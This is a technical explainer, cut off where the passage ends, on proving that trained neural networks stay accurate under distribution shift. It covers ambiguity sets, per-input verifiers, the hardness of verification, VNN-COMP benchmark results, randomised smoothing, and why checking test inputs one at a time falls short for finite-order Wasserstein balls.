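# Verifying Distributional Robustness After Training: Why Sets of Distributions Are Harder to Check Than Single Inputs

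## What does it mean to verify a trained model against a set of distributions?

Verifying a trained model against a set of distributions means proving that its average error stays below a stated limit for every distribution in the set. Such proofs are needed because ordinary tests measure a model's performance on data from one source, but people often use the model on data from another. A proof over a set of distributions limits the error for every source within some distance of the tested one, including sources from which nobody has collected data. The verification is *post hoc* when the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are already fixed and nobody retrains the model to make the proof easier.

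A *model* is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an answer. For example, a neural network might take a chest X-ray and return "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A *loss* $\ell$ scores an answer against the true diagnosis $y$; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The patients of one hospital form a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of X-ray and diagnosis. The *expected loss*, or risk, is the average loss over that distribution, which for the 0–1 loss is the error rate. The hospital can't observe all of $P$, so it estimates the risk from a *test sample* of diagnosed X-rays that were not used in training. *Distribution shift* occurs when the network is used on data from a different distribution $Q$, such as that of a second hospital.

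A model can perform much worse on data from a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and tested it both there and on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH. On a third collection, from Indiana, it was 0.756, but that collection held only 39 pneumonia cases and the difference from 0.802 was not statistically significant. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classifiers, reports that a network trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou dropped from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% when tested on images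 from Qatar and Bangladesh.

### Three guarantees

What could someone prove about the network before it moves to the second hospital? The narrowest useful statement concerns a single X-ray $x$ with diagnosis $y$:

$$\ell(f(x'),y)=0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le r.$$

In words, the network gives the right answer on this image and on every image within distance $r$ of it. Proving this is called *per-input verification*, and programs called network verifiers do it. The largest $r$ for which the proof succeeds is a *certified radius*. The guarantee covers every tiny alteration of one patient's image but doesn't extend to other patients' images.

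A guarantee about one known distribution concerns the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]\le c.$$

The network's average loss over all the patients of the first hospital is at most $c$. Individual patients may still get wrong answers, and the bound is not guaranteed for patients from elsewhere.

The distributional guarantee replaces the single $P$ with a whole set $U$:

$$\sup_{Q\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f(X),Y)]\le c.$$

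"Sup" stands for the highest value, or the limit that the values approach if none is highest. The formula means that the average loss is at most $c$ whichever distribution in $U$ the patients come from. The set $U$ is called the *ambiguity set*, and the quantity on the left is called the *worst-case risk*.

The distributional guarantee is the strongest in the sense that it includes the other two as special cases. If $U$ contains only $P$, it becomes the guarantee about one hospital. If $U$ contains every distribution on images within $r$ of one X-ray, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst image, and the guarantee becomes the per-input one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) state this second equivalence for any closed set of inputs in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Neither the per-input guarantee nor the one-hospital guarantee implies the other. A network can be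 correct on every image near one X-ray and wrong on most others, or have a low error rate and still change its answer when a few pixels change.

The guarantee for one distribution is also the cheapest to obtain, because sampling is enough. Let $L$ be the true error rate at the first hospital and $\hat L_n$ the error rate on $n$ independently drawn test X-rays. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result on averages of bounded random quantities, gives

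$$\Pr\big(|\hat L_n-L|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For a margin of one percentage point ($t=0.01$) and 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01. Solving for $n$ gives $\ln(200)/(2\times 0.01^2)$, or about 26,500 X-rays. This number does not depend on how many weights the network has or how many pixels are in the image. Halving the margin takes four times as many X-rays, about 106,000, while raising the confidence to 99.9% at the original margin takes only about 38,000.

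This depends on two conditions. First, the draws must be independent, and in real collections they often aren't. For example, the 42,396 Mount Sinai X-rays came from 12,904 patients, and two images of one patient carry less information than images of two patients. Second, the weights must be fixed before anyone draws the sample. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) shows that the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true risk for a fixed loss function, but is too low on average if someone chose the model by minimising that same sample average. Post hoc verification meets the second condition if the test sample is fresh.

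Sampling cannot verify the distributional guarantee in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality requires samples from the distribution being tested, and an ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, most of which do not correspond to any real hospital. Testing the network at a dozen more hospitals would yield a dozen values of $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$, and the worst-case risk could exceed all of them. The verifier therefore has to solve an optimisation problem over probability distributions, and the difficulty of that problem depends on the choice of $U$.

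### Reweighting inputs and moving them

The set is usually a ball containing all distributions within a given *radius* $\rho$ of a *reference distribution*. In practice, the reference is the test sample, such as a set of $n$ X-rays, with weight $1/n$ on each image. A divergence ball only allows changes to these weights, so the same X-rays appear more or less often. A Wasserstein ball also allows changes to the X-rays themselves, so it can include images that were never in the sample.

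An *f-divergence* measures how far the new weights are from the old. If image $i$ gets weight $q_i$ instead of $1/n$, the divergence is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(nq_i),$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function that is zero at 1, so that unchanged weights cost nothing. Taking $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and $\varphi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A *divergence ball* of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution whose divergence from the reference is at most $\rho$. Under both of these choices, a distribution that puts any weight at all on an image outside the sample has infinite divergence, so the ball contains only reweightings. Total variation, with $\varphi(s)=|s-1|/2$, is an exception. Its ball admits a little weight on wholly new images unless a further condition forbids it, and much of the literature imposes that condition.

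Part of the difference between the two hospitals was a reweighting of this kind. Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. If only that proportion changed to the NIH's, and the images within each group stayed the same, the new distribution would have a chi-squared divergence of 0.48 from the Mount Sinai one. Going from the NIH proportion to Mount Sinai's gives a divergence of 9.2, because each of the few NIH pneumonia cases would have to count 28 times as much. Such a shift can lower a network's accuracy. Outside Guangzhou, the network in *NeuroPlast* caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases but correctly identified only 59.4% of normal images. With those two rates, a network would be right about 73% of the time at Mount Sinai's proportion of pneumonia and about 60% of the time at the NIH's.

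Yet the proportion of pneumonia cases cannot explain the fall in AUC, which compares cases with pneumonia to cases without and does not depend on how many there are of each. The images within these groups must have differed between the hospitals, or perhaps the labels did, since separate text-processing systems had extracted the diagnoses from each hospital's reports. The images certainly differed, because a network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The two distributions barely overlap, so no reweighting of Mount Sinai's images produces the NIH's, and a divergence ball around the Mount Sinai sample excludes the NIH distribution. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give this limitation as the reason to prefer Wasserstein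 balls when a model must handle unseen data.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least effort that turns one distribution into another, if one thinks of each as a pile of sand. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. If $d(z,z')$ is the distance between two points, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

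where "inf", the counterpart of "sup", picks out the cheapest plan. For order 1 this is the average distance that the sand travels. For order 2 it is the root-mean-square distance, which penalises long journeys more. For order infinity it is the longest journey that any of the sand makes, however little sand makes it. The *Wasserstein ball* of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution with $W_p(P,Q)\le\rho$. When only the images should change and not the diagnoses, Sinha and colleagues make the cost of changing a diagnosis infinite.

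The order affects which distributions a ball of a given radius contains. Suppose 100 test X-rays lie far apart. Retouching every one by a distance of 0.1 puts the new distribution 0.1 away from the old in all three orders. Changing only one X-ray, by a distance of 10, also gives an order-1 distance of 0.1, but the order-2 distance is 1 and the order-infinity distance is 10. An order-1 ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains the distribution with one drastically altered image, while an order-infinity ball of the same radius does not. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) states the general rule that, at equal radius, the worst-case risk is highest for order 1 and can only fall as the order rises. At order infinity no image may move further than $\rho$, so the worst-case risk is essentially the average loss when each test image is given its own worst change.

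### Certificates, estimates and attacks

Computing the worst-case risk exactly is intractable for a Wasserstein ball and a general loss. Published figures for it are therefore usually approximations, some above the true value and others below it.

A *certificate* is a proved upper bound on the worst-case risk. The best-known example uses the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss, the largest rate at which the loss can change as the input moves. If that constant is $K$, then moving the data by an average distance of $\rho$ can raise the average loss by at most $K\rho$, so the loss on the reference distribution plus $K\rho$ is a certificate. An *attack* approaches from below. Someone constructs a particular distribution inside the ball and computes the model's average loss on it; the worst case is at least that bad. So

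$$\text{attack}\ \le\ \text{worst-case risk}\ \le\ \text{certificate}.$$

An *estimate* can be above or below the true value. One common kind replaces the Lipschitz constant with a number computed from the slope of the loss at the test points. Chu points out that this approximation holds only as the radius shrinks to zero and is not a true upper bound. If the loss is flat at every test image but rises steeply a short distance away, the estimate is far too low.

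Suppose the pneumonia network has an error rate of 10% on the test sample, an attack raises it to 18%, and a certificate proves that it cannot exceed 60%. The worst-case error rate is then between 18% and 60%. The gap could be this wide because the attack is weak or because the certificate is loose, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone. Even if a hundred more attacks failed to exceed 18%, that would not prove that 18% is the limit. A certificate of 100% would be *vacuous*, meaning true but of no use to the hospital. For accuracy, the attack gives an upper bound on the worst case and the certificate gives a lower bound, which is vacuous at 0%.

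### Where the idea came from

The idea of guarding against a set of distributions long predates deep learning. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor choosing how many papers to order, knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the least favourable demand distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this arguably the first work of its kind. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973 and others revived in the late 1990s, uses no probabilities and optimises for the worst single outcome in a set, which often proved too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation, a name that Rahimian and Mehrotra trace to Delage and Ye's 2010 work, falls between planning for one known distribution and planning for the worst outcome.

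Early ambiguity sets mostly followed Scarf in fixing a mean and a variance. Very different distributions can share both, so these sets included many that ample data would rule out. Researchers therefore turned in the 2010s to balls around a reference distribution. The approach reached deep learning in about 2017, when Sinha and colleagues trained neural networks against distributions near the training data in Wasserstein distance and computed certificates for the trained networks.

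Nearly all of this work chooses a decision, or trains a model, to make the worst-case risk small. Post hoc verification keeps only the inner half of the problem, holding the model fixed and searching over distributions. For example, Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, checks whether a fixed network meets a safety condition for every input distribution with a given mean and covariance, the kind of set Scarf used. Kishida bounds the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases, a stricter measure than the expected loss. The method extends an earlier technique that required every input in a bounded region to be safe, and both reduce to convex optimisation problems that standard software can solve.

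## How is a single input checked, and how far has that got?

A per-input verifier has to show that no image within a given distance of one X-ray changes the network's answer. The network gives each possible diagnosis a score $s_i(x)$ and answers with the highest-scoring one, so the answer stays right as long as the true diagnosis $y$ outscores every alternative. The verifier therefore looks for the *margin*, the smallest lead that the true diagnosis has anywhere in the ball:

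$$m=\min_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \min_{i\neq y}\ \big(s_y(x')-s_i(x')\big).$$

If $m$ is above zero, the network is correct on the whole ball. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states the problem in this form for the usual distance, under which every pixel may change by up to $r$ at once.

The minimum is hard to find because most networks that verifiers handle consist of layers of *ReLU units*. Each unit takes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and outputs $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A unit is *active* when $z$ is positive and *inactive* otherwise. As long as no unit switches between the two, each score is a linear function of the input and the minimum is easy to compute. Every switch puts a kink in the function, and a network with thousands of units can have many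 local minima, so a downhill search from $x$ can miss the lowest one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input number $x$, two units and two diagnoses. Unit A outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and unit B outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The true diagnosis scores A's output plus 0.4, and the other diagnosis scores B's output. The lead of the true diagnosis is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.4.$$

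At the test input $x=0$ the lead is 1.4. Does it stay positive for every $x$ between −2 and 2?

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, layer by layer. Here $x+1$ lies between −1 and 3, so A is between 0 and 3, while B is between 0 and 2. Combining the lowest A with the highest B gives a lead of $0-2+0.4=-1.6$. This is negative, so the method fails to prove that the lead stays positive. But no single input produces that combination, because A is 0 only if $x$ is −1 or less, and B is 2 only if $x$ is 2. The method doesn't track how the two units are related, and in a deep network this makes the bounds looser with every layer.

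*Linear bound propagation* keeps some of the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines in $x$. Between −2 and 2, the graph of B never rises above the line joining its two ends, $x/2+1$. The graph of A never falls below the line $a(x+1)$, for any slope $a$ from 0 to 1. With $a=1$, the lead is at least

$$(x+1)-\Big(\frac{x}{2}+1\Big)+0.4=\frac{x}{2}+0.4,$$

which is lowest at $x=-2$, where it equals −0.6. With $a=1/2$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the lead is at least −0.1 everywhere. No other slope does better, so these bounds also fail, though only just. In a network with many layers, the verifier substitutes lines for units from the output back to the input, until it has one linear function to minimise over the ball.

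*Branch-and-bound* closes the remaining gap by treating the two sides of a kink separately. Suppose the verifier splits on unit B. If $x\ge 0$, B outputs $x$ and A is active, so the lead is exactly $(x+1)-x+0.4=1.4$. If $x\le 0$, B outputs 0 and A outputs at least 0, so the lead is at least 0.4. The lead is positive in both halves, so the proof is complete. If the bound on one half were still negative, the verifier would split that half again, on unit A.

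| Method | Lead proved for $x$ from −2 to 2 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | at least −1.6 | 0.7 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | at least −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | at least −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Linear bounds and one split | at least 0.4 | no limit |

All four rows describe the same network, so a small certified radius can mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier used a method that takes little compute.

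A verifier that only computes bounds is *incomplete*. Any proof it finds is valid, but when it fails to find one, it can only report "unknown". A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks because, once it has fixed every unit as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly.

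### Hard in the worst case

A network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units, and a complete verifier may have to check exponentially many of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no method can avoid this in general, because the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but an algorithm that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. A certificate requires proving that there is no counterexample, which is the complementary problem and is *coNP-complete*, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes.

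Katz and colleagues' 2017 claim was correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in each half of the proof. Katz and colleagues had assumed that a counterexample is quick to check without showing that one can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. They had also encoded logical puzzles as networks in a way that allowed fractional solutions, which don't correspond to any true-or-false answer. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

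A more recent paper, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), shows where the difficulty comes from by building a ReLU network from a logical formula. The formula has $k$ clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three statements is true. The network uses four ReLU units per clause, and its highest output over all inputs is exactly $(k-u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied. The output can therefore reach $k/3$ exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to check the first would also be a fast way to decide the second, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

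Soltanalian proves that adding a little random noise to the weights of such networks does not always make them easy to verify. Under a standard assumption, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, even at a fixed noise level. This theorem concerns the worst starting network, so it does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

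The number of inputs matters too. For a network of $\ell$ layers with $d$ inputs, simple enumeration takes roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, where $n$ grows with the number of units. This is feasible for two or three inputs but not for the thousands of pixels in an image. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that essentially no method can do better in the worst case, assuming a common conjecture about how long logical puzzles take to solve.

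### Why practice does better

Many units never switch within a small ball. In the worked example, unit A is active throughout any ball of radius less than 1, so only B needs a split. Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, and a unit that cannot switch needs no split. The exponential growth in running time therefore depends on the unstable units, which may be a small fraction of the total. Good bounds reduce the running time further by settling large groups of combinations at once.

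Katz and colleagues saw this on 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allows about $10^{90}$ combinations, but their verifier could ignore many of the units and shrink the search by an order of magnitude or more. It still took seconds to days to check each property, and some runs never finished. By 2026, three programs could settle all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions within 116 seconds each.

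A program called Relusplitter creates harder tests for verifiers by rewriting a network to have more unstable units while computing exactly the same function.

### What verifiers can do now

The ACAS Xu result comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every team's verifier on equally priced cloud machines. A team earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams entered that year, one of which later withdrew, and that there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the July 2026 edition had thirteen verifiers, 24 regular benchmarks and 6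 extended ones.

The verifier α,β-CROWN won both times. It combines linear bounds, whose slopes it tunes automatically, with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit averaged about 2 minutes 20 seconds per question. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

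| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
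| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to check. α,β-CROWN solved every problem involving VGG-16, the largest network, but some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers were much harder to check, even though they are about two thousand times smaller and the benchmark's designers had already cut them down to two or three layers. They use the architecture behind language models, which contains more complicated functions than ReLU.

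The 94% also depends on which questions the benchmark proposers choose, and they often throw out the easy ones, so it isn't the chance that a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary network and image. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain linear bounds could certify. As a result, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that tries an attack and then linear bounds without branching, proved nothing there, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 cases. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple solved 46%. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, where α,β-CROWN answered 36 of the 45 questions, all with counterexamples.

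One benchmark is called "real-world distribution shifts", but it still checks one input at a time. For each handwritten digit, a second network generates slanted versions, and the verifier must determine whether the classifier is right on all of them. Six verifiers solved all 72 questions. The benchmark does not test average performance over a changed population of digits.

Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof is detected only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It received no penalty, but the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. The organisers eventually want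 verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put in its standard form in 2019, needs only the network's predictions, whereas branch-and-bound needs access to its internals. To classify an image, the user makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common prediction. This whole procedure is treated as a new model, called the *smoothed* model.

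Suppose that the network answers "pneumonia" on a noisy copy of $x$ with probability at least $p$, and that $p$ is above one half. Then the smoothed model answers "pneumonia" on every image within Euclidean distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The formula works because moving the image by a distance $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap. However erratic the network is, the move can lower the probability of "pneumonia" no further than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\delta/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\delta<R$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, for example, $R$ is 0.64.

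The verifier must estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate has a chosen probability of error. If that probability is 0.1% per image and the verifier draws 100,000 noisy copies, even unanimous answers show only that $p$ is at least 0.99993. This limits $R$ to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise raises the limit but also makes the copies harder to classify.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so a bigger network only makes each run slower. Cohen and colleagues certified a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and reached 49% accuracy at radius 0.5 with every pixel free to change. That radius is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 colour values, shifts each by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

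The certificate also covers only the smoothed model. A hospital that keeps using the original network gets no guarantee, and one that switches to the smoothed model has to run the network many times per X-ray. Ordinary networks also tend to do badly on noisy images, so developers usually train them on such images first, which means the method is no longer purely post hoc. A later section covers versions of smoothing that address distribution shift.

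### From single answers to certified accuracy

The exact methods get as far as they do because each check is self-contained. The verifier searches one bounded region and doesn't have to handle probabilities. The answer for one image doesn't affect the answer for another, so the verifier can check ten thousand images in any order or all at once.

*Certified accuracy* is the fraction of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that the classification holds throughout the ball. Because each image gives an independent yes-or-no result, Hoeffding's inequality applies to this fraction as it does to ordinary accuracy. With 10,000 fresh test images, the measured fraction is within 1.6 percentage points of its population value at 99% confidence.

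Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained to be easy to verify, a practice covered in a later section. Three of these networks show the pattern. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, and a radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to 2 levels out of 255.

| Network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
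| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

An image on which the verifier runs out of time counts as 0, even though the network may well be robust on it. The true share of robustly correct images therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network at radius 2/255, and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy. Over all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ended without an answer, which at 1,000 seconds each is almost 35 days of computing.

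## Why is it not enough to check every test input separately?

Certified accuracy comes from checking images one at a time, but it is already a guarantee about a set of distributions. The set is the Wasserstein ball of order infinity around the test sample, in which no image may move further than the radius. Papers on attacks usually write this radius as $\varepsilon$ instead of $\rho$. In that notation,

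$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big].$$

The left side is the worst-case risk over the ball, and the right side is the quantity that per-input verification bounds.

The equality follows from two inequalities. If $Q$ is in the ball, some transport plan produces it without moving any image further than $\varepsilon$. The loss on each moved image is then at most the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the left side can't exceed the right. Conversely, replacing every image with the worst one within $\varepsilon$ gives a distribution that is also in the ball, so the left side is at least as large as the right. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values, and *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations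 via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves it for the error rate.

For example, the standard-width CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at radius 2/255. It is therefore right at least 66.0% of the time on every distribution made by shifting the colour values of each test image by up to 2 levels. Checking every test input separately is enough for this set of distributions.

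Checking every test input separately is not enough for a ball of finite order, because the radius limits only the average distance that images move or, at order 2, the root-mean-square distance. At order infinity, every image has the same distance limit, and an adversary picking the worst distribution in the ball can't transfer one image's unused distance to another. At a finite order, the adversary can leave images that are hard to attack unchanged and move easier ones farther.

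### Ten inputs and a shared budget

Suppose a model classifies ten test inputs correctly, and their distances to the nearest input it misclassifies are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. With a radius of 0.25, a per-input check finds that only the first input can be turned into an error, so the worst-case accuracy at order infinity is 90%. The adversary has used a distance of 0.2 out of a total allowance of 2.5 across the ten inputs.

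At order 1, the adversary can divide a total distance of 2.5 among the inputs in any way. Each flipped input adds 10 percentage points of error, so the best plan is to flip the inputs that need the least movement first. Moving an input only part of the way to an error, or further than necessary, wastes some of the budget. At order 2 the plan is the same, but each input uses up the square of the distance it moves, and the total budget is $10\times0.25^2=0.625$.

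| Distance to nearest error | Running total, order 1 (budget 2.5) | Running total, order 2 (budget 0.625) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.38 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.38 |

At order 1, moving the first five inputs uses 2.4 of the adversary's budget and leaves 0.1. Moving all of the sixth would use 1.0, so the adversary moves only a tenth of that input's weight. The new distribution then contains the original sixth input, with 9% of the total weight, and an altered copy with 1%. In all, 51% of the weight is misclassified, so the worst-case accuracy is 49%.

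At order 2, the first three inputs use 0.38 of the budget. The remaining 0.245 covers 68% of the fourth, which needs 0.36, so the worst-case accuracy is about 63%. The model, test inputs and radius are the same in all three cases, but the worst-case accuracy is 90%, 63% or 49% depending on the order.

The cheapest-first rule is a special case of a formula in Blanchet and Murthy (2016), *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, who wanted to bound quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin when the assumed model is slightly wrong. Let $A$ be the event of interest, here the set of inputs that the model misclassifies. Let $c(x,A)$ be the lowest cost of moving $x$ into $A$, which for order $p$ is the distance raised to the power $p$, and let $\delta=\varepsilon^p$ be the budget. Then

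$$\sup_{Q}\ Q(A)=P\big(c(X,A)\le u^*\big),$$

where the supremum is over the ball and $u^*$ is the cost level at which flipping everything that cheap or cheaper uses up the budget. In other words, the worst-case probability of an error is the ordinary probability of being close to one. Blanchet and Murthy derive this from a dual problem, which the next section explains.

This form of the formula requires the total cost to rise smoothly with $u$. With a finite sample, the cost rises in jumps, so Blanchet and Murthy split the weight of the last input and move only enough of it to use up the budget. In the order-1 example, including the sixth input raises the average cost from 0.24 to 0.34. The budget is 0.25, so the share of that input's weight to move is $(0.25-0.24)/(0.34-0.24)$, or one tenth, as before.

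A finite-order ball therefore corresponds to a per-input check at a larger radius. In the example, this radius is 1.0 for order 1 and 0.6 for order 2, except at the split input. $\varepsilon$ alone does not determine the radius, which also depends on how far all the inputs are from an error.

### Why yes-or-no verdicts are too little

A standard verifier reports only a verdict at one radius, not those distances. Suppose it runs on the ten inputs at radius 0.25, finds a counterexample for the first and certifies the other nine. That result settles the order-infinity question but proves nothing for order 1.

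The verdicts are consistent with all nine certified inputs having an error just beyond 0.25. Flipping those nine would then use about $9\times0.25=2.25$ of the adversary's budget of 2.5, and flipping the first would use at most another 0.25, so the adversary could flip every input. The best lower bound on order-1 accuracy that follows from these verdicts is therefore 0%, although the true figure is 49%. The order-2 bound is also 0%.

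Verdicts at a larger radius do give a bound. The calculation is elementary and rests on Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity with average $m$ can be $r$ or more at most a fraction $m/r$ of the time. Let $D$ be the distance that a randomly chosen piece of the data moves. In an order-$p$ ball the average of $D^p$ is at most $\varepsilon^p$, so

$$\Pr(D\ge r)\le\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^p.$$

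If an input has a certified radius of $r$, its answer can't become wrong unless it moves at least that far. So if a fraction $a$ of the test inputs is correct and certified to radius $r$,

$$\text{worst-case accuracy}\ \ge\ a-\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^p.$$

For order 1, the added error is at most $\varepsilon/r$. Verdicts at a single radius cannot give a tighter bound, because if every certified input had an error just beyond $r$, the adversary would achieve this one.

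Losing no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy therefore requires a certified radius ten times as large as $\varepsilon$ at order 1, and about 3.2 times as large at order 2. Verifiers are weakest at larger radii, because more of a network's units can switch and the bounds loosen. The CIFAR-10 network, with 66.0% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, has an order-1 accuracy of at least 56.0%, but only for $\varepsilon=0.2/255$, an average shift of a fifth of one brightness level. The network trained for radius 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, which guarantees 25.5% at $\varepsilon=0.8/255$. Limiting the order-1 loss to 10 points at $\varepsilon=8/255$, the usual radius in attack benchmarks, would require certifying images to radius 80/255, almost a third of the full brightness range.

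A general bound by Chu gives the same ratio, $(\varepsilon/r)^p$, when every test input is certified to $r$. But this bound depends on the input closest to an error. In the ten-input example, that input is 0.2 from an error, which is less than the radius, so the certificate allows an error rate of 100%. Chu also proves a lower bound, which amounts to giving each input an equal share of the budget and letting the adversary split that input's weight. In the example, this gives an error rate of 39%. Finding the exact answer, 51%, requires each input's distance to an error.

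### Measuring the distance to an error

A verifier can approximate these distances by repeating its check at different radii. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* for twelve networks that classify handwritten MNIST digits. For each image, they ran a binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, where 1 is the full brightness range. They call the largest radius at which an input is provably safe its *critical radius*, and the collection of these values over many inputs a *robustness distribution*.

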